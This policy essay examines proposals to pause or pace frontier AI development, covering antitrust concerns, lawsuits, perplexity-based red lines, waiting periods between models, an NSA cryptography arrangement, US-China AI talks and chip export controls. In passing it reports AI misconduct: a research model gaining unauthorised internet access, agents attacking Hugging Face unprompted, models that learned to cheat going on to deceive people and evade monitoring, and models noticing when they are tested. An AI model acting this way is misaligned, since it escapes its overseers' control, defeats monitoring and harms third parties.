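A 1999 European Commission decision is encouraging for supporters of a pause. Washing-machine makers with more than 90 percent of the market had agreed to stop making or importing their least efficient machines. The Commission accepted that this limited choice, but approved the agreement because it would save electricity and reduce pollution. It estimated the benefits to society at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. Buyers would also save on their electricity bills.

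In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The agreement had slowed technology that would have protected the public. A pause in AI development could do the same if it stopped research that made models safer as well as more capable.

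A pause would be harder to defend than the washing-machine agreement, because nobody can calculate the value of preventing a disaster that might not happen anyway. The EU also exempts some joint research, but usually only if the competitors in the project have a combined market share of no more than 25 percent. Felstead quotes the reasoning behind the exemption, which is that consumers should benefit from "a quicker launch" of new products, whereas frontier developers would be asking permission to delay theirs.

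### A suit to stop the same companies

The *Buist* plaintiffs accuse AI companies of agreeing to slow down, but other plaintiffs want the companies to stop developing the most advanced models. On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they are seeking the halt under California's laws against unfair business practices.

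Four companies are defendants in both cases, and both sets of plaintiffs rely on what the companies' leaders have said publicly. The subscribers cite statements in favour of slowing down as evidence of an agreement, while the nonprofits cite warnings that AI could threaten humanity as evidence of danger. An executive who explains why the industry should slow down may therefore help both sets of plaintiffs.

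The suits are legally compatible. A company that stops because a judge orders it to has not conspired with its rivals, so a victory for the nonprofits could produce a common halt without an antitrust exemption. The order would also bind Meta, which is not a defendant in *Buist*. A settlement would be riskier. If the five companies negotiated a joint slowdown to end the case, they would again be making an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that settling a lawsuit does not by itself exempt an agreement from antitrust law.

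To grant the nonprofits' request, a judge would have to decide which models are too advanced, when work could resume and how to monitor five companies, without a statute that answers those questions. An order could also leave out equally capable developers that nobody had sued. The small number of defendants makes it easy to bring them all into one courtroom, but it does not help the judge decide where to set the limit.

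## Red lines on capability, speed and cryptography research

A red line is a stated limit on what a developer may build or do, with a consequence for crossing it. A judge, legislature or group of companies that halted AI development would have to decide where that limit lies. Since September 2025, campaigners, the two leading developers and a US intelligence agency have suggested limits on dangerous uses of AI, AI capability, the speed of progress and cryptography research.

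### What a red line needs

A speed limit on a road works because police can measure a car's speed, usually before the driver hits anyone. A court can then decide whether the driver broke the limit, and the driver has to pay. A red line for AI needs the same four things:

1. Someone can measure whether a developer has crossed it.
2. A breach shows before it does harm.
3. Someone other than the developer has the authority to judge.
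4. A consequence follows.

A limit can fail if violations are discovered late, if the regulator cannot penalize them, or if the companies decide where the limit lies. Scientists reported the secret CFC-11 emissions years after they began, the Swiss regulator could not fine Credit Suisse, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments set their own risk thresholds.

Having few developers helps most with measurement. It gives nobody the authority to judge, and it can make a severe penalty harder to use.

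### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to back them with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals, but their companies did not sign.

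The call left governments to decide what the red lines would be, who would judge a breach and what would follow. Its organisers gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot switch off. Some of these would be much easier to check than others. Before releasing a model, a laboratory can test whether it is able to copy itself, but an outsider can hardly find out whether a government has connected a model to its nuclear command.

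That same week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI." By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement. The small number of developers could not make it easier to reach, because the call was for a deal among states, and the United Nations has 193 members.

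### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 needs only a few laboratories to agree. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

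perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N).

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. The perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

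Researchers usually quote the average before the last step, 1.39 in the example, and call it log-perplexity or pretraining loss. The table lists OpenAI's figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column converts each figure into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigned to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI links to it |
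|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities," not yet known |

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to "common limits," based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He expects the current ones to become less reliable, and models to notice more often when they are being tested.

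Developers would have to agree on red lines quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. At the newer rate, it falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. The acceleration may be partly an artifact, because OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a small set of its own code.

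A perplexity limit gives early warning because a developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent and before anyone outside the company can use it. However, the proposal is weak on authority and consequences. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the proposal on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and for proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

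The Canadian researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy "way of saying there are no limits." This criticism is a little harsh, since Pachocki had named both a range of scores that worries him and a kind of milestone, but it is fair about enforcement. Larger groups have also written vague promises, so the small number of laboratories didn't cause this one, but it didn't prevent it either.

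### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's pretraining loss, which laboratories rarely disclose, and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan compared loss with scores on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses. The table shows his figures for four OpenAI models, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

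| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

All these models are from 2024 and 2025, and pretraining has mattered more since then. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz went through OpenAI's graph. He found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 but would catch more of it now.

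Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If this also holds for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a strict limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The reduction would be smaller if laboratories that could no longer improve pretraining put more effort into everything else, as they might.

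Kaplan also objects that developers can game perplexity by training differently or changing the format of the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an absurd example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite. The model would satisfy every limit and could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but Larsen and colleagues think that to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden.

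Developers can also get different scores without cheating, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the same word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/2, and has a perplexity of 2. Their predictions are equally good. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit per token would make its models look closer to the limit than they are. That gave Anthropic a commercial reason to dislike the proposal, though the comparison of o3 and GPT-4.5 is just as damaging to the proposal whoever makes it.

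*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two published curves but not their heights, because each laboratory uses its own data and units. This problem seems solvable. Developers could use the same units by counting characters instead of tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared set of test texts.

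A harder problem is that perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose one model chooses between two words ten times and always gives the right word a probability of 0.6. It is right every time and has a perplexity of 1.67. Another model gives the right word a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.4 once. It is wrong once but has a lower, and so better, perplexity of 1.11. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model.

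Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage. In that stage, a model learns whatever earns the reward, including cheating. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that laboratories could use the time under a limit to find better training methods, which would let them jump ahead when the limit ended.

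Larsen and colleagues share that worry about stored-up progress, because a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole its methods, could catch up very quickly. They would still like the leading companies to adopt the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because even an incomplete standard slows development and can be improved. They would also restrict research on better training methods.

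Kaplan prefers to combine three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would catch more of what makes a model dangerous but leave more to argue about. If one measure is over its limit and the other two are not, somebody has to decide whether the developer must stop, and neither company has said who would.

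The exchange does show an effect of having few companies. The two leaders each published data that helps the other, within two weeks of each other. But the two companies, which both say they want a limit, could not immediately agree on what to measure. Kaplan describes limits that each laboratory could adopt on its own, which also carries less antitrust risk than a contract between them.

### A waiting period between models

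Amodei's November essay is an outline for legislation, so it deals more directly with who would judge. Amodei sets out five principles:

1. developers must assess the risks of their models,
2. outsiders test the models and audit the companies,
3. embedded evaluators work inside the companies,
4. speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human direction, and
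5. the government helps set the pace of the frontier.

The outline would let the government block risky training. Under its most specific limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. People could use that time to study the new model before it helps build its successor.

The wait would slow a runaway process far more than ordinary progress. Suppose a developer needs six months to build each much stronger model. A 90-day wait would lengthen that cycle to nine months at most, and less if staff kept working with the older model during the wait. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait could lengthen the cycle from one month to four. Even if building took no time, a developer could produce only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait.

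The number of days is easy to check, but Pachocki and Kaplan's disagreement also applies to the words "much stronger." A developer could also divide one large improvement into several small ones, none of which would start the count of days. The evaluators would have to see which models the company's researchers and agents were using. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three things they could track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. With that access, they could spot a breach before the next model existed. A law could establish who judges a breach and what the penalty is, as in the bills in Congress that would let the government block a model.

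Amodei still opposes a general pause. He thinks it is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can make the technology safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. He thinks Amodei has to believe that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but he doubts that this will stay true for much more capable systems. If he is right, researchers might finish a wait of two or three months knowing that a model was dangerous but not how to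 fix it.

Mowshowitz is also unconvinced by the "Race to the Top," because Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead on safety, and that makes others race too. He considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate," so he thinks this is a poor trade, especially as Amodei admits that a company can influence its rivals from second place. He also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want to fit in, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

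Two days before that essay, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to perplexity but had not named a concrete measure. Kaplan's reply, four days after the complaint, partly addressed it by naming three things to measure, but proposed no limits for them.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. On the first point, Amodei's essay improves considerably on the draft bill Anthropic circulated earlier in the autumn.

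### OpenAI stops on its own

OpenAI had already shown that a leading developer can pause work without an agreement. From September 20 to October 1, 2026, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Greg Brockman signed the White House accord during the pause.

An unauthorised internet connection is a good trigger for a pause because it is a clear yes-or-no event, can be recognised without a capability index, and can come to light before the model does damage. But OpenAI alone decided that the event was serious enough for a pause, and it alone decided when to resume. It later announced that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The pause was more than a gesture because those changes address its cause.

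Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost." At the recent average pace, an eleven-day pause means giving up about 0.4 points of progress on the Epoch index. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but OpenAI led Anthropic by only 0.3 points in June. A 90-day pause would mean giving up about 3.5 points, and no recent model has led for much longer than 90 days. A company in a close race can therefore stop for a week or two to repair a fault without falling far behind. If it stopped for three months to wait for better safety research, it would probably lose its lead unless its rivals stopped too.

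OpenAI itself draws that conclusion, arguing that shared rules are needed to keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. It has an obvious interest in rules that bind its competitors, as DuPont did when it asked for international limits on CFCs.

### A narrow limit on cryptography

Anthropic, OpenAI and the National Security Agency (NSA) came closest to a working red line in December 2026. While testing unreleased models over the preceding months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and had reported them to the US government. On December 2, the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had made such discoveries. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research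 and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

The companies replied on December 5 in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), and did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Their public limits therefore cover who may know about the weaknesses and use them, while the research itself can apparently continue.

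Only three days passed between the government's announcement and the companies' statement, though they had been consulting since the first reports. It surely helped that there were only two companies, and that both dealt with an agency that understands the subject better than almost anyone. It also helped that the companies gave up little. Neither sells attacks on encryption, and their own systems depend on it, so they had the same interest as the government. Customers lose nothing when a company keeps a method of attack secret, but a slower model would give them a reason to sue.

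Cryptography research is also easier to measure than general capability, because a mathematician can check whether an attack works. But outsiders cannot see whether a laboratory is still looking for new attacks, and a leak might be discovered only when a criminal used it. The NSA has the expertise to judge a breach. Neither it nor the companies have announced a penalty, although both companies would remember the export controls imposed on Anthropic in June.

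Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the limit is in the right place, because the companies have not named any affected algorithm. As The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts, the government published two notices on December 2 that were hard to reconcile. The NSA wrote of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but according to the joint notice there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief warns that two laboratories and a few officials are becoming the private owners of this knowledge. A larger group might have taken longer to agree, but it would probably have included someone with a reason to object to the secrecy.

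The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, raised a different objection that week. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is a stronger objection to the pause the NSA reportedly requested than to what the companies did, and the companies cite her in their statement. Keeping a method secret while continuing to look for flaws gives defenders time. If researchers stopped looking, they would not know what an attacker might already have found.

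The discoveries give her some support. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third with similar models could do so too, though the companies do not say whether they found the same ones. Both are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It uses different mathematics and does not share the flaws. They had expected the move to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so a developer outside the arrangement could have models as capable as these by about the summer of 2027. Any bank or hospital that had not switched by then would depend on the weaknesses staying secret, which the two American companies could no longer ensure by themselves.

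## The United States and China: rules across borders and control of chips

A limit that Anthropic and OpenAI accept does not bind a laboratory in Beijing. An international rule could, and few governments would need to sign it, because nearly every leading developer is under US or Chinese jurisdiction. But the US and Chinese governments each have reason to fear that the other would sign the rule and then secretly break it.

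### What the two governments put in writing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The think tank Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

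Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI before the dialogue resumed. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next US president. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume them. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

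Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced written terms on AI, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The two countries established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits," with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two versions match closely except in terminology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House told reporters both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," but the Chinese text still calls the technology AI.

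The incident channel could be valuable even if the two sides never agree on anything else. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked. If they had attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have had to guess whether the US government was responsible, and a quick call might have prevented retaliation. The channel was also easy to agree on because it limits neither side. The quoted terms don't define an incident or require either side to report one.

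### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

| Point | Where it appears | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments | Written |
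| A dialogue and an incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments | Written |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI safety (November 2026) | News coverage of the talks | Press report |
| AI "always under human control" (November 2026) | China | Its own account of the talks |
| Humans involved in all military decisions made with AI (November 2026) | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Television interview |

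Bessent's claim would be the most important if it held. He made it on CNBC the day after the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Involving humans could mean anything from a general approving a list of targets that AI has drawn up to a general spending a week checking it.

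The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel but will keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The same split appears in the *International AI Safety Report*, which lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated experts to advise on it.

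Chinese warnings have become more serious. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Because the journal is written to guide party officials, the essay is harder to attribute to self-interest than an appeal to Washington would be. China's developers are behind, so it has an obvious interest in asking the leading developers to slow down.

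Britain hopes to bring in more countries. On November 30, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact." It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China belong to the G20, but the group makes decisions by consensus and cannot penalise a member. The compact could therefore easily end up as vague as the remarks in Shenzhen.

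### Whether restraint would give China the lead

Even AI companies willing to be regulated alongside their American rivals have reason to resist a rule that does not cover Chinese companies. A rule that slows five companies equally does not change their ranking, but a sixth company outside the rule gains on all of them. For the same reason, DuPont opposed limits on CFCs that applied only in the United States.

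How quickly Chinese developers would catch up depends on how much American developers slow down. If American developers cut their pace by a fraction x while Chinese developers keep theirs, a lead of L months lasts L/x months. The average lead of seven months would last seven months after a complete halt, 14 months at half the pace, and almost six years if the pace fell by a tenth. Chinese developers might also slow down, since they would have less to learn from.

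Many influential Americans reject even that trade. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects examples. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals."

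Amodei is more willing to slow down, but he wants to keep the American lead because he fears leaving powerful AI to authoritarian states.

Rendall and colleagues answer that racing carries three dangers of its own. The first is that the United States might lose. The second is that the race might start a war, since each side could fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could believe they were ahead, and a government that was falling behind might hand nuclear decisions to machines to react faster. The Soviet Union set a precedent by building a partly automatic system for launching its missiles. The third danger is that people lose control of AI, in which case it wouldn't matter which country had won the race.

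They grant that some analysts are less worried about war. The political scientist James Fearon, for instance, argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. Their strongest claim is that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." If that is right, American talk of a race could push China into one.

People who disagree about this usually disagree about how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one, and about what China is doing. The first question corresponds to enmity in the race model. Someone who sees little difference between the two victories has no reason to accept extra risk of disaster. On the second, a state can start a secret programme whatever its officials publish, so many in Washington and Beijing will see restraint as naive until each side can check on the other. The most practical thing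 to check is the supply of chips.

### How many chips a large training run needs

The chip industry is even more concentrated than AI development. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them, along with Google's rival chips. TSMC prints the chips' finest features with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments that controlled what these three companies sold could affect every developer in the world, including those that never agreed to a rule.

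A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, shows why chips matter so much. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at most. In practice, it spends much of its time waiting for data, so suppose it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. Then

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for 96 days. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost $900 million. The chips and their cooling would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

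A project of that size involves orders, construction sites and power lines that another government can notice. But many data centres of the same size only run finished models for customers, and from outside they look the same as those used for training. The training run also gets easier to hide each year, because newer chips do more than twice as many operations per second and better methods reduce the operations needed for a given capability.

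### Four years of export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has used its position in this supply chain to limit China's access to computing power. Its policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Broad controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| November 2023 | Licences required for sales to Chinese-owned companies in any country |
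| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule plans worldwide licensing, including for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces presumed refusal for chips such as Nvidia's H200 |
| May 2026 | Guidance restates the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad |
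| November 2026 | New limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies |

The January 2026 change matters because the H200 is an improved H100. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must have the chips tested independently in the United States, guard against remote use by others, and certify that American customers have enough supply. The government still bans the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China. But if it licensed 30,000 H200s to one Chinese company, that company could carry out the run in the example without breaking any rule.

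The May guidance dealt with a different gap: Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have been able to buy chips there that they could not buy at home (Quartz, 2026). Even after the guidance, a Chinese company could rent chips that someone else owned, because physical export controls did not cover renting, as a Republican congressman complained in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

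The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers rented computing. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need licences to sell to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

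Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so a data centre reaches the threshold with about 760 of them. At the speed in the example, 760 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, but they could repeat DeepSeek's V3 run, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, in four months.

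The Bureau also warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, much as members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. But those members had agreed on the penalties together, while the United States is setting rules for other countries' data centres on its own.

### Smuggling and slow enforcement

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there is little direct evidence. If 140,000 chips were in one place, they could complete the run in the example in three weeks, but smuggled chips usually end up scattered among many buyers.

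US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and writes that some of the chips may have gone to China. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of a server, a tenth of that sum would buy 30,000 chips.

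The Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026, Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to it, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The new rule came out that month. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement from Commerce's own Bureau of Industry and Security, noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

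With one dominant seller, the government could easily tell whose records to request. It still did not hurry, because strict enforcement threatened a trade truce that the president valued. Bank regulators similarly hesitated when a firm was too important to punish.

TSMC also supplied China unintentionally. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million AI chip components for Huawei, China's leading chip designer, which had ordered them through other companies. US rules now treat an advanced chip from an unapproved designer as restricted unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and the November rule leaves manufacturers fewer ways to do so.

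### Whether the controls slowed China down

China makes its own AI chips, but far fewer than it wants. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government has not allowed it. So SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has to use older machines, which need more steps and waste more chips. In June 2025, the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Output has probably grown since then. Even 200,000 would be enough for a few frontier training runs, if China used them for nothing else.

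Some Chinese developers have confirmed that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. He had little reason to exaggerate, since Washington could take the remark as evidence that its policy was working.

Test scores are harder to interpret. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones since 2023. If the controls had been crippling, that gap should have grown as training runs became larger. The controls may have done little, or they may have kept the gap from closing. DeepSeek's V3, which commentators often cite as proof that the controls failed, does not settle the matter because the company trained it on H800s. Nvidia designed those chips to fit within the 2022 limits and sold them legally until the US government tightened the limits a year later.

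Chip export controls probably limit how many people can use Chinese AI more than they limit the quality of the best Chinese model. A developer can concentrate scarce chips on one training run, but it needs many more to serve hundreds of millions of customers or run large numbers of AI agents. If agents come to do most AI research, that shortage will matter more in the race to develop better AI.

Scarcity also gave Chinese companies a reason to find substitutes. DeepSeek reworked its software to get around the slow connections between H800s. In 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, so Beijing was by then willing to give up some computing power to help its own chipmakers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen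 from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He was defending Nvidia's sales, but the decline is consistent with customers switching.

Substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol because a company that had one no longer needed CFCs. Substitutes for foreign chips have the opposite effect, because each good chip that China makes for itself reduces the number that foreign governments can count or withhold. The controls may therefore work best in their first years and gradually weaken the concentration they depend on.

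Export controls on chips also complicate the talks on safety. The November rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The United States could offer chips in return for verified limits, but it would give up the computing advantage that lets it slow down safely. Brookings lists the link between the safety talks and the controls among the questions the two governments still have to settle.

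### What chips could prove

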